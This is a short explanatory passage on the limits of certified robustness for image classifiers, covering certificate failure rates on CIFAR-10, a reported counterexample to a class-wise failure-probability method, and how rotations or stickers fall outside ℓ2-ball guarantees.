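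A certificate can also be false. With a failure probability of 0.1% per image, an average of up to ten of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images could have an invalid radius. Mistakes in the statistics can raise this rate, and Delattre and colleagues give a counterexample to the method used in two earlier papers to divide the failure probability between classes.

A valid certificate guarantees only that the label stays the same within an ℓ2 ball, even if the label is wrong. Rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object usually moves the image far outside the ball, where the certificate gives no protection.
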